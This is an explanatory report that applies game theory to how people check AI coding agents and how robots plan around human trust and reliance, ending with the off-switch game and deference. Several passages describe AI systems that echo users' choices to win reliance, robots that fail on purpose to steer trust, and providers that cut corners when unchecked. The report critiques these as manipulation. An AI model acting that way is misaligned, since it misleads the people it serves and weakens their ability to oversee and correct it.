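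In equilibrium, the provider is careless on one fix in 16 and the engineer checks one fix in four. She averages 7.75 and unknowingly releases a faulty fix in 4.7% of tasks (3 in 64). *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) gives the general theorem that every conventional two-player inspection game has exactly one equilibrium, with some violations and some inspections.

Each player's probability depends only on the other player's payoffs. The provider is careless with probability v/(r − e + L) = 1/16, which is what the engineer gives up to make a check divided by what she gains by catching a failure. The engineer checks with probability 1/4, which is what the provider saves by being careless divided by its penalty. The same two ratios appear in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), where a citizen decides whether to commit a crime and an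 inspector decides whether to inspect.

### Larger penalties and cheaper checks

An engineer who wants more careful work might push to double the penalty to 8. If she kept checking one fix in four, carelessness would lose the provider 1 on average, so it would always be careful. But then she would have no reason to check. The two sides settle only when she checks one fix in eight, and the provider is still careless on one fix in 16. The next table compares this change with some others.

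| Change | Careless fixes | Checked fixes | Faulty fixes released | Engineer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/16 | 1/4 | 4.7% | 7.75 |
| Penalty rises from 4 to 8 | 1/16 | 1/8 | 5.5% | 7.75 |
| Cost of a check falls from 1 to 0.5 | 1/32 | 1/4 | 2.3% | 8.38 |
| Damage from a failure rises from 10 to 90 | 1/96 | 1/4 | 0.8% | 7.96 |
| Provider pays the penalty of 4 to the engineer | 1/20 | 1/4 | 3.8% | 8.00 |

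The larger penalty doesn't change either player's average payoff, but it lets more faulty fixes through because the engineer checks less. When checking takes less effort, the provider is careless half as often. Greater damage from faulty fixes even leaves the engineer slightly better off, because she is more willing to check and the provider has to be careful more often to keep her from checking everything. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes the same effect of penalties in a game between an AI solver and an auditor. Earlier writers on inspection called it the "paradox of penalties".

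The result depends on who receives the penalty. If the provider pays it to the engineer as a refund, catching a failure is worth more to her, and a refund of 8 lowers the rate of carelessness to 1/24. The employer in *A quantum extension to inspection game* also gains when he catches a failure, because he keeps the wage of any worker he catches shirking. In that game the worker shirks with a probability equal to the cost of an inspection divided by the wage, so a higher wage reduces shirking. It also reduces inspection.

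Better technology can also fail to benefit the user. Suppose careful work succeeds 95% of the time. The engineer is still indifferent about checking when 15 fixes in 16 work, so the provider can be careless on only one fix in 76. If careful work improves to 100%, carelessness rises to one fix in 16, and the overall failure rate doesn't change. If careful work succeeded only 90% of the time, she would check every fix and the provider would never be careless. These figures rest on the most doubtful assumption, that the provider is careless as often as her checking allows.

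### Why penalties may still work

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* reports that laboratory experiments have confirmed half of the prediction. Higher penalties reduce inspection, but offenders also respond to them more than the mixed equilibrium predicts. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* points to a weakness in the theory that may help explain this. The equilibrium requires perfectly rational players who randomise in exactly the proportions that make their opponents indifferent. A provider that hears the penalty has doubled is more likely to weigh it against how often its work has been checked. By that comparison, carelessness is no longer worthwhile, and it remains so until the engineer notices that the fixes have improved and checks less often, which could take months.

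The engineer can also do better than the mixed equilibrium by committing in advance to check a fixed share of fixes. If a tool picks 26% of fixes at random and blocks their release until she has read them, carelessness loses the provider 0.04 on average, so the provider is always careful. She then averages 9 − 0.26 = 8.74, compared with 7.75 in the mixed equilibrium and 8 under a company rule to check everything. Larger penalties now help her, because with a penalty of 8 the tool needs to pick only 13% of fixes and she averages 8.87.

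*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) gives a similar result for an inspector who has a fixed number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If he can commit to his mixed strategy, the other side obeys the rule as long as inspections remain. But if an engineer can check only two of five fixes, and the provider can count her checks, the provider has no reason to take care once she has made both.

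Commitment is hard to keep because every check the tool requires will find nothing wrong, and before a deadline she will want to switch the tool off. She could have someone else do the checking. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites earlier work on a principal who can't make a binding promise to inspect. In that work, a separately rewarded supervisor restores commitment but may collude with the party being inspected.

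Some changes to the numbers remove the mixed equilibrium. If the penalty is below 1, the provider gains from carelessness even when she checks every fix, so she should stop delegating. If a check costs her more than 2.4, the provider would be careless more than 15% of the time in the mixed equilibrium, so she should again write the fix herself. The 15% limit follows from the earlier reliance threshold of 0.85. Imperfect checks also weaken her position. If she catches only 80% of failures, she has to check 31% of fixes to deter carelessness, and the provider is careless on 7.8% of all fixes.

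None of this applies to an agent that can't respond to checks. If its success rate is fixed at 0.9, a penalty changes nothing, and the engineer only has to compare 0.9 with her thresholds. To find out whether an agent works more carefully when it expects a review, she could announce a review for a random half of her requests and then check the work on all of them.

### Trust as checking less often

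When the engineer and the provider expect to deal with each other many times, she can punish carelessness by leaving. Suppose they expect 50 tasks, careful work earns the provider 1 per task, and she leaves for good if she catches a careless fix. Carelessness on the first task saves the provider 1 but risks the 49 it would earn from the remaining tasks, so she deters it by checking more than one fix in 49. The minimum checking rate is still the saving divided by the penalty, but the penalty now grows with the number of tasks they expect. If they expected only 20 tasks, she would need to check more than one fix in 19.

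*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models trust as checking less often after a run of good behaviour. Under this report's definitions, that is a pattern of verification rather than an attitude. Pairs of players meet repeatedly in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In each round, a player gets 1 if both cooperate, 0 if both defect, 2 for defecting against a cooperator and −1 for cooperating with a defector. Checking what the other player did reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. Each player follows one of five strategies.

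| Strategy | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Cooperates and never checks |
| Always defect | Defects and never checks |
| Tit-for-tat | Cooperates first, then checks every round and copies the other player's last move |
| Trusting cooperator | Plays tit-for-tat until the other player's cooperative moves outnumber its defections by three, then cooperates and checks a quarter of the time; returns to tit-for-tat if it finds a defection |
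| Trust exploiter | Plays tit-for-tat until the same point, then always defects |

The exploiter resembles a provider that uses its best model during a customer's first weeks and a cheaper one afterwards. Han and colleagues call it the worst case for trust because it knows exactly when the trusting player stops checking. They suggest that users avoid revealing when they will stop.

Over 50 rounds, two tit-for-tat players average 0.75 points per round, because checking every round lowers their scores. Two trusting cooperators average about 0.93. An exploiter paired with a trusting cooperator defects for about four rounds before a check exposes it. It ends with roughly 10 points in total, compared with 46 for a trusting cooperator paired with another. With these payoffs, exploiting trusting players becomes profitable only if they check less than about once in 29 rounds.

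Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 players who use the strategies and tend to copy players with higher payoffs. This tendency is weak. A player who compares herself with someone earning 1 more per round copies that person with a probability of 52.5%, compared with 50% by chance. New strategies occasionally appear at random. The researchers measure a strategy's success by the share of time in which the whole population uses it.

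Trusting cooperation was the most common strategy when the cost of checking was between 0 and about 0.3. Tit-for-tat also did well when checks were free, but it declined quickly as the cost rose. At high costs, the population mostly defected. Trusting cooperators did best with a moderate rate of checking, because frequent checks cost them too much and rare ones let exploiters prosper. When the cost was low and trusting players seldom checked, the presence of the two trust-based strategies reduced cooperation below the level tit-for-tat would have achieved in their absence.

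Han and colleagues also varied the stakes by multiplying the game's payoffs while holding the cost of a check constant. In relationships of about 20 rounds, trusting cooperation did well at medium stakes. At very low stakes, checking cost too much compared with the gains from cooperation, and defectors took over. When the payoffs were a thousand times larger, exploiters dominated because a few rounds of defection gained them more than the cooperators could make up in the remaining rounds. Longer relationships widened the range of stakes at which trust succeeded.

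Based on these results, Han and colleagues expect people to use trust-based strategies more with intelligent agents than with each other, because an agent's actions are harder to verify. Their simulations support this only for costs up to about 0.3, and higher costs favoured defection. The prisoner's dilemma is also an awkward model of the engineer's choice. It assumes that the user does best by defecting against a cooperative agent, which in their example means refusing to use it and asking for a human adviser. The engineer gets 9 from using a careful agent and 6 from refusing it, so she has no reason to defect. The model also assumes that every check reveals the truth, and no people took part in the study.

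The reason to keep checking after trust has formed does carry over. An engineer facing a fixed success rate could stop after 15 successful checks, when her estimate passes the threshold. But a provider that adapts could learn this rule and become careless once she stops checking.

### Changing what the user gains from checking

In the inspection game, the engineer's own payoffs determine how careful the provider is, so changing the consequences of an unnoticed error for the person who accepts it can improve the work. Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026) propose changes on the user's side in *Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML. They treat decision support as a repeated mechanism, meaning a set of rules designed to influence how players behave. In each round, the assistant gives a recommendation and signals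 its uncertainty, and the user either accepts the recommendation or spends effort verifying it. Her next choice depends on the consequences that the interface attaches to this one.

Suppose a coding agent marks some fixes as 97% likely to work and others as 85%. The engineer should accept the first kind and check the second, because her threshold for accepting is 93.75%. But if her employer bears all the damage and she bears only the effort of checking, she will accept both and the signal will have no effect. A score that deducts 16 points for each wrong fix she accepts and 1 point for each check gives her a reason to treat them differently. She then loses an average of 0.48 points when she accepts a fix of the first kind and 2.4 when she accepts one of the second. In game theory, separation means that different signals or types lead to different actions. Doula and colleagues aim for something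 close to this, which they call a near-separating regime.

*The Confidence Game* reports that, in a pilot study with 180 participants, its mechanism increased verification and cut blind acceptance of wrong outputs by roughly half. The treatment combined feedback after every item with a scoring rule for the user.

Halving the number of faulty recommendations that users blindly accept is a large effect, but whether it makes them better off depends on how many extra checks it takes. If an engineer receives 100 fixes and blindly accepts three faulty ones instead of six, she gains 3 × 16 = 48, so she comes out ahead only if she made fewer than 48 additional checks. A user who checks more of everything could catch the same errors and still end up worse off, so the signal should be judged by whether people direct their extra checks to the recommendations marked as uncertain.

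The two parts of the treatment also differ in how easily an employer could copy them. A score only changes the consequences of a mistake for the user, and a company could adopt one right away. Feedback after every item requires someone to know each right answer. The engineer usually learns whether a fix worked only if she checks it or if it later causes a failure she can trace back to it.

The assistant's signalling rule never changed, so the pilot measures only the users' side of the game. If the inspection game is right, a scoring rule that makes users lose more from errors would also make the provider careless less often. Testing this would require an agent or provider whose effort could change during the study.

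### When a whole population stops checking

A provider that can't tell its customers apart responds to the overall share of fixes that they check. An engineer who checks nothing can then still get careful work because other customers check theirs. Economists call this free riding, and Hila argues that it could lead whole populations of AI users to verify too little.

Hila distinguishes five strategies for using AI. In reflective augmentation, a person adopts a conclusion only after reconstructing the reasoning for themselves. In collaborative synthesis, the person and the AI refine a result over several turns. In supervisory verification, the person audits each output before using it. In instrumental delegation, the person accepts outputs by default until errors become obvious. In selective offloading, the person switches among the other four according to the stakes, as when an engineer reads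 only the fixes that touch payment code.

People switch between these strategies depending on how much they trust the AI, what errors they notice and how much effort checking takes. Hila expects users who care most about understanding to delegate more as their trust grows and less when errors appear. Cautious users verify everything at first and later check selectively. Users who care most about output check little from the beginning, so they discover errors late and have little reason to change, a pattern Hila calls throughput lock-in.

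Hila models the collective problem as a prisoner's dilemma between responsible and delegative use. The payoffs are given only as letters: T for delegating while the other person is responsible, R if both are responsible, P if both delegate, and S for being responsible alone, with T > R > P > S. This order comes from the definition of a prisoner's dilemma and is not based on data, so whether real users face one depends on how their errors affect other people.

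In the running example, suppose two engineers each maintain code that the other uses, and their agents succeed with a fixed probability of 0.95. Accepting a fix unchecked is then worth 8 to an engineer, and checking it is worth 7.8. Suppose also that each unnoticed failure harms her colleague by 10, or 0.5 per task on average.

| | Colleague checks | Colleague accepts unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer checks | 7.8, 7.8 | 7.3, 8.0 |
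| Engineer accepts unchecked | 8.0, 7.3 | 7.5, 7.5 |

Each engineer gains 0.2 by skipping the check, whatever the other does, but when both skip it, each gets 7.5 instead of 7.8. This is Hila's ordering, but it holds only for a narrow range of success probabilities. Below 0.9375, each engineer wants to check for her own sake. Above about 0.96, failures are so rare that both are better off when nobody checks. The range widens with the number of people who depend on the code. If ten colleagues each lost 10 from a failure, the dilemma would persist until the agents succeeded more than 99% of the time. The economist Mancur Olson, on whom Hila draws, argued that free riding is worse in large groups because each member's share of the collective benefit is smaller.

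Hila also describes how, even without free riding, people who still verify fall behind once most others delegate, and may give up checking to keep pace. Suppose a manager bases deadlines on the output of engineers who never check, which raises the effective cost of a check from 1 to 2. At p = 0.9, an engineer who used to check every fix would then accept them all. Hila calls the result delegation lock-in, extending Brian Arthur's theory of how an inferior technology can persist because so many people already use it.

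The utility of a way of working can be written as P/C + rn, where P is the quality of its results, C is the effort it takes, n is the number of people who have adopted it, and r is now the benefit of doing what others do. Hila assumes that quality eventually falls as adoption spreads, because errors accumulate and people lose the skill to spot them. Suppose we measure n as the share of users who delegate, and that quality is 10 − 4n and effort is 2. As delegation spreads from no one to everyone, quality falls from 10 to 6. Utility still rises from 5 to 6 if r = 3, but falls from 5 to 4 if r = 1.

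The formula alone doesn't establish a trap. When utility rises with adoption, delegators are better off on this measure, so the harm must fall on someone else or on something the formula leaves out. When utility falls, people will stop delegating unless the alternatives have also become worse. To show which case applies to an actual group of users, Hila would need a second formula for people who keep verifying, as well as measurements of r and of how fast quality declines.

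Hila also does not regard lock-in as inevitable, because a persistent minority of reflective and cautious users may keep a population from converging on delegation. Hila models disclosure of AI use and tracking of sources in small groups as a coordination game, where everyone prefers a high standard as long as the others keep to it too. Small groups can often agree on a standard by talking. Larger ones may need institutions that impose disclosure rules, audits and penalties.

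Auditing users creates another inspection game, between the institution and the users who are supposed to check the agent's work. In the example with two engineers, each gains 0.2 by skipping a check, so a fine of 2 deters skipping if auditors look at more than one fix in ten. If the auditors choose how often to look, raising the fine to 4 may halve the number of audits without making the engineers check more often.

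## Agents that plan around human reliance

An engineer who commits to checking 26% of fixes does better than one who decides each time, because the provider adapts to her rule. An agent can gain in the same way by moving first. If it can predict when a person will follow its advice, it can choose its current advice partly to influence whether she follows its later advice.

### Leaders and followers

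In a leader-follower game, one player commits to an action or a rule, and the other observes it and responds. Economists also call this a Stackelberg game, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to describe competing firms. The leader chooses by backward induction, predicting the follower's response to each option and then picking the option with the best outcome for itself. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a version in which a robot or car plans around a person's predicted best response. For example, a car may edge towards a gap because it predicts that the driver behind will slow down.

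The leader therefore needs a model of the follower, and the model may be wrong. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shows that in two-by-two games a leader can exploit an accurate prediction about the follower, and still do about as well in the long run as its best fixed action if the prediction is inaccurate. *When the Correct Model Fails* (Salinas-Rodriguez, Rogers and Li, 2025) proves that a leader who learns more about the follower partway through the game can do better by starting with a wrong model than with the right one.

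### Advice for one round and for two

Suppose a coding agent advises the engineer on two faults and has the same payoff as she does. For each fault, she first picks an approach, and the agent has a better one. On the first fault, her approach is worth 7 and the agent's is worth 8. On the second, hers is worth 4 and the agent's is worth 9. If the agent contradicts her on the first fault, she switches to its approach half the time, and she then follows its suggestion on the second fault with probability 0.4. If it endorses her approach to the first fault, that probability is 0.8.

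| Advice on the first fault | First fault | Second fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend the better approach | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Endorse her approach | 7 | 8 | 15 |

If there were only one fault, the agent should recommend the better approach. With two, endorsing her weaker choice for the first fault loses 0.5 now but gains 2 later. Endorsing it remains the better plan as long as the two approaches to that fault differ by less than 4.

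The result depends on how she reacts to being contradicted. If she still followed the second suggestion more than 70% of the time, candid advice would be better over the two rounds combined.

Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested a similar trade-off on people, although their robot gave up an early payoff to reveal its limits. A person and a robot arm cleared a table three times, scoring one point for each object that ended up in a bin. The robot was the leader, meaning it moved first. It could knock a bin off the table while reaching for a bottle, and it couldn't lift the farther bottle unless someone emptied it first. The participants didn't know about either limit at the start.

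| | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Robot takes the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Robot tries to take both | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model assumes that the person at first clears only cups. Each time the robot tries an action, she learns the best response to it with probability 0.9. If there are only one or two rounds, the robot should stay idle. Over two rounds, staying idle earns 4, compared with 3.8 for repeatedly taking the nearer bottle and 3.6 for repeatedly trying both. Over three rounds, staying idle earns 6, taking the nearer bottle earns 6.78 and trying both earns 7.56, so the robot should try both bottles from the start, even though it scores 0 in the first round.

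Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this plan with one that assumed a person who learned anything would learn everything. Under the second plan, the robot took the nearer bottle first and then tried both, expecting the person to have worked out that the other bottle was too heavy. Six of the ten participants in one version had not worked this out. Across 60 participants, the robot that assumed people would learn less scored 42% higher when it had to infer what they had learned, and 52% higher when the experimenter asked them. Its model was still too optimistic, because it assumed 90% of participants would have learned to empty the bottle by the second round and only 73% had.

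### An aid that sometimes agrees

Heintzman and Williams (2021), in *A Predictive Autonomous Decision Aid for Calibrating Human-Autonomy Reliance*, designed an aid that follows the endorsing strategy. Their example is a search for a lost person, in which a human operator assigns search tasks to drones and volunteers. Each round has four steps:

1. The operator picks a task without help.
2. The aid suggests a task, which may or may not be the same one.
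3. The operator keeps her choice or switches to the suggestion.
4. The team carries out the task and receives a reward.

The operator relies on the aid when her preference for doing so, P, reaches a threshold θ. P follows her belief B about the aid's capability, which is updated every round:

new B = B + b₁(C − B) ± b₂(1 − B)

new P = (1 − s)P + s × (new B) + random noise

C is the aid's true capability, which the model assumes the operator can see on her screen. The b₁ term moves her belief towards C. The b₂ term is the agreement effect, which Heintzman and Williams added to an existing model of reliance. This term is positive if the aid's suggestion matches her first choice and negative if it doesn't. They call s the inertia of her preference, though in the equation a higher s makes P follow her belief faster.

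Suppose C is 0.8, B is 0.6, and b₁ and b₂ are both 0.03. Agreement raises B to 0.618. Disagreement lowers it to 0.594, even though the aid is better than the operator thinks. If P was 0.59, s is 0.5 and there is no noise, P becomes 0.604 after agreement and 0.592 after disagreement. If the threshold θ is 0.6, she relies on the aid only after agreement. Unlike the engineer's reliance threshold, θ doesn't come from payoffs, so an operator in this model relies on the aid just as readily when an error would be disastrous.

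The aid can't observe her preference or her first choice, so it estimates both. It predicts the choice with a neural network that takes her last five choices and a description of the current options as input. It estimates the preference by running its own copy of the reliance equations. If the copy indicates that she will rely on the aid, the aid suggests the task with the best expected result. Otherwise it suggests whatever the network predicts she has already chosen. Suggesting her predicted choice loses nothing in the model, because she would have ignored better advice anyway, and it avoids the penalty for disagreeing.

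The aid isn't given the operator's values of b₁, b₂, s and θ, so it updates its estimates of them after every 250 choices using approximate Bayesian computation. This method simulates a model with many random parameter values and keeps those whose output resembles the observed data, which here is the operator's record of relying on the aid or not.

Heintzman and Williams trained and tested the aid on choices that 926 people had made between pairs of gambles. For example, one gamble might pay 3 with a 25% chance, and the other 4 with a 20% chance. Each person played 30 games of 25 choices, for a total of about 694,000 choices. The network predicted about 83% of choices correctly in validation, though the paper later gives this figure as about 80%.

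The operator's first choices came from gambles made by people who never saw an aid, and the operator's reliance came entirely from the equations above. Heintzman and Williams compared their aid with a myopic one that always suggested the best option.

| Operator's threshold θ | Increase in average reliance over the myopic aid |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% to 8% |
| 0.6 | 7% to 12% |
| 0.7 | 8% to 28% |

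The increase was generally larger for operators who were harder to persuade. But the equations made the simulated operators respond to agreement, and the aid's internal model of them used the same equations. The simulation therefore shows that the aid can exploit this habit if people have it, but does not test whether they do.

The comparison also omits total reward, which the aid was supposed to maximise. More reliance need not mean more reward. If the aid wrongly predicts that the operator will ignore it, it recommends the choice she would have made anyway. She then counts as relying on the aid, even though it did not change what she did.

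### Adaptation with bounded memory

Robotics researchers had built planners of this kind several years earlier, for machines that carried tables and picked up bottles. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) considers a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot's sensor works better if the robot faces the door, but the person may prefer to turn the table the other way. If they push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

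Their model describes the person by a single number, her adaptability α. When she sees the robot following a different plan, she switches to its plan with probability α and otherwise sticks to her own. She considers only the last few steps, which is why the model's name includes "bounded memory". Nikolaidis and colleagues preferred this model to an equilibrium because a person with little time who doesn't know what the robot will do is unlikely to calculate one.

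The robot starts with equal probabilities for five evenly spaced values of α, from 0 to 1, where α is the probability that the person will switch to the robot's direction. If she keeps to her own direction after seeing the robot's, its average estimate of α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and a second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. The robot keeps pushing towards the better goal while she seems likely to switch, then gives way.

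In an online experiment with 69 participants, 57% of those who worked with this robot ended up using its plan, compared with 26% of those whose robot learned their preferences by swapping roles with them. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that never gave way. The researchers expected stubborn participants to come to trust the robot over repeated trials and then adapt more, but a further experiment with 43 people didn't support this.

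In a pilot study where the model had a one-step memory, the person and the robot sometimes kept switching to each other's plans. The robot misread a person's return to her original plan as a willingness to adapt. This happened in 23% of cases, so the main experiment used a three-step memory.

A robot that can't move the table alone has a practical reason to compromise. Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, studied a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. Only the robot's movements affect this task, so a planner that maximised task reward would ignore the joystick. They therefore subtracted 0.32 from the planner's reward for each step of disagreement. The better goal was worth 11 and the other 10, so about three steps of disagreement cancelled the gain from insisting on the better goal.

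Of the 16 people who used the adaptive robot arm, nine steered it to the better goal in the last trial. Of the 17 people whose arm simply followed their wishes, 15 chose the worse goal every time. An arm that always went to the better goal scored highest, but people trusted it less than the adaptive one.

### Trust as a hidden state

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that estimates how much a person trusts it. The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process, a model in which part of the situation is hidden and the planner keeps probabilities for it. The robot can see which objects remain on a table, but the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, is hidden. The robot reaches for an object, and the person then lets it continue or picks up the object herself.

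| Outcome | Water bottle | Can of fish | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Given these payoffs, the person should let the robot take the glass only if its chance of success is above 3/4, and the can only if it is above 2/3. She loses nothing by letting it try a bottle. The robot's objective is the team's total reward, and trust matters only because it changes how often she intervenes.

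Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot and rated their trust after each step. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further if it had been high before the failure. A model in which trust affects decisions fitted people's choices only slightly better than a model without that effect, despite having more parameters.

The trust-aware robot planned to take the bottles first, while people were unlikely to intervene, and the glass last. A myopic robot went for the glass immediately because it was worth the most. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention lowered the score. In an online test with 201 people, those working with the trust-aware robot intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass, and their teams scored significantly higher. A test with a real robot and 20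 people gave the same result. Average trust didn't differ significantly between the two robots, so the order of the objects seems to have mattered more than the final level of trust.

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, so the person should intervene, and too much trust becomes the problem. They allowed the robot to fail on purpose and reduced the reward for a bottle to 0.3. The planner had the robot reach for the can first, to see whether the person would step in. If she didn't, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that she would stop it before it touched the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9, so the plan is worthwhile if it makes her at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, this planner had an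 average reward of −1.36, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. Chen and colleagues did not test the deliberate failures on people in this study.

More recent work has applied models with trust as a hidden state to other settings. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted one to 16 people's choices and estimated a 94% chance that a person started out with low trust, perhaps because the robot had failed during practice. The sample is small for a model meant to guide how a robot behaves towards new people.

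*Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) models a system that advises construction workers to rest or drink water. A worker follows a recommendation with a probability equal to her trust. The system minimises a weighted sum of lost health and lost working time. The paper compares a planner that looks two steps ahead with another trained by reinforcement learning to consider the long run. For workers whose trust changed quickly, the two-step planner withheld recommendations because they would take up working time without improving health much. The long-run planner made those recommendations and gradually built trust.

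All the workers were simulated, and the rule for trust oddly lowers a worker's trust when she takes the system's advice to rest and recovers well, because it then counts the advice as unnecessary. If the system advises rest and her health is still poor at the next step, her trust rises because the advice looks justified.

*Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) tested human participants, comparing assistance timed by a machine policy with assistance they requested. In its image-classification study, trust ratings averaged 3.06 with the machine's timing and 2.90 with the participants' own, a difference that was not significant. Letting a machine decide when to help therefore didn't noticeably damage trust in that study, but this is only weak evidence about machines that change their advice to win trust.

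### Whether winning reliance is manipulation

An aid that endorses a choice it would otherwise have advised against gives the person false evidence. She is likely to treat its agreement as a second opinion, even though the aid has only predicted what she already thought.

Suppose the engineer has to pick one of two draft fixes and picks the working one 70% of the time. If a candid agent that judges drafts correctly 90% of the time endorses her choice, the chance that her draft works rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 95%. This is above 0.9375, her threshold for skipping the check. If the agent was only echoing her, the chance is still 70%, so skipping the check is worth 3 to her and checking is worth 6.8. She therefore loses 3.8 if she takes the echo for a candid endorsement and skips the check. In Heintzman and Williams's model, she loses nothing from an endorsement that she was going to ignore.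 An engineer who knew about the echoing would disregard it, as she would a confidence report from an agent that always bluffs.

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, describe how people who don't know a robot's objective tend to infer it from the robot's actions, assuming these are the best ones for that objective. A robot that models this inference can choose its actions for the impression they make, and so pursue its objective more efficiently. This isn't always bad for the person. In their user study, robots that planned this way behaved more communicatively, and people became more involved in the task.

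Heintzman and Williams reply that an aid should calibrate reliance to its ability, not simply maximise it, so they don't let the aid overstate its capability on the operator's screen. But the agreement effect also changes the operator's belief about that capability. When b₁ and b₂ are equal and C is 0.8, an operator whom the aid always agrees with ends up believing that its capability is 0.9. On average, her belief settles at the true value only if the aid agrees with her exactly half the time. Heintzman and Williams also leave lowering excessive reliance to future work, so the aid they simulated can only correct reliance that is too low.

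Calibration should also require people to tell when an agent is right, not only to rely on it the right amount on average. If an agent is right 70% of the time and a person follows 70% of its advice at random, she follows bad advice 21% of the time and rejects good advice another 21%. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (2025) defines perfect calibration as being able to tell when the AI is right, and measures miscalibration by the reward a team loses when it follows wrong opinions. An aid that echoes people's own views makes them worse at telling when it is right, even if it brings their average reliance to the right level.

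The designs differ in what they maximise, and most don't count reliance as a good in itself.

| Design | Objective | Role of trust or reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Search-and-rescue aid | Total task reward | A means to reward, but the main result reported |
| Table-carrying robot | Team reward, with early rewards counting more | None in the objective |
| Joystick-controlled arm | Value of the goal reached, minus a penalty for disagreement | Protected through the penalty |
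| Table-clearing robot with hidden trust | Team reward | A means to reward, which the robot may raise or lower |
| Health adviser | Less lost health and working time | A means to compliance |

A planner can pursue a good objective by deceptive means, so a good objective doesn't settle the objection. A useful test is whether the plan would still work if the person knew about it. The robot that tried to lift both bottles passes, since its failure revealed a real limit and an explanation would have worked even better. Starting with the water bottles probably passes too, although success with a plastic bottle is weak evidence that the robot can handle a wine glass. Echoing and deliberately dropping bottles both fail, even though dropping bottles protects the person from a serious mistake.

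Chen and colleagues' robot arm couldn't speak, which partly justified having it communicate by failing. A coding agent can tell the engineer that it is unreliable on payment code, and she has reason to believe it if its payoff matches hers. A planner that models her reliance is more dangerous when their payoffs differ. If its objective is the provider's revenue, the same method will find whatever mix of agreement and candour keeps her paying.

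A planner that maximises the team's reward still needs someone to define that reward. In the joystick experiment, participants first said which bottle they wanted, and the researchers then made the other one the better goal. The robot was right to insist on that bottle only because its designers had set the payoffs that way. Outside a laboratory, a person may have a good reason for her choice that the robot's objective leaves out.

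## When the agent should defer to the human

An agent that suspects its objective leaves something out may do better by letting the person decide. The engineer relies on the agent when its chance of success is above her threshold, and the agent can likewise decide whether to defer by comparing its judgement with hers.

Suppose a coding agent finds an old database table it could delete. Deletion is worth 10 to the engineer if she no longer needs the data and −10 if she does. The agent's payoff is the same as hers, but it puts the probability that she no longer needs the data at only 0.6.

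### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot's choice of whether to defer to a human. Both receive a payoff U if the robot takes a certain action, but only the human knows what U is. The robot moves first and can act without asking, switch itself off, or wait for the human, who then either lets it act or switches it off.

| | Human would allow the action | Human would switch the agent off |
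|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | U | U |
| Agent waits | U | 0 |
| Agent switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Acting is worth E[U], the average of U over everything the agent thinks possible, and switching off is worth 0. Without the human, the agent can therefore get max(E[U], 0), the larger of the two. If it waits and she never errs, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The payoff is then max(U, 0) in each case, or E[max(U, 0)] on average. The value of deferring is the difference:

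E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

In the example, deleting the table is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the engineer stops the deletion whenever it would do harm. The value of deferring is therefore 6 − 2 = 4.

This value is never negative, because a human who makes no mistakes decides after learning U, while the agent has to make one choice for all cases. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has a negative expected value. The value is zero if the agent already knows whether the action is good. It also depends on the human basing her decision on U. If a random power cut stopped the agent half the time, waiting to see whether the power failed would be worth only 1.

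Researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues had earlier tried to make an agent corrigible by adding terms to its payoff, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the agent has a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

### Human error and the cost of asking

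Now suppose the engineer gives the wrong answer with probability q. She approves a good deletion with probability 1 − q and a harmful one with probability q, so waiting is worth 6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q. This is better than acting if and only if q is below 0.4.

If answering also takes time worth k to her, waiting is worth 6 − 10q − k, and the limit on q falls to 0.4 − k/10. With k = 1, the agent should ask only if she errs less than 30% of the time. With k = 4, it should not ask even if she never errs.

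More generally, let p be the probability that the action is good. Waiting is then worth 10(p − q) − k, and it is the best choice when

q + k/10 < p < 1 − q − k/10.

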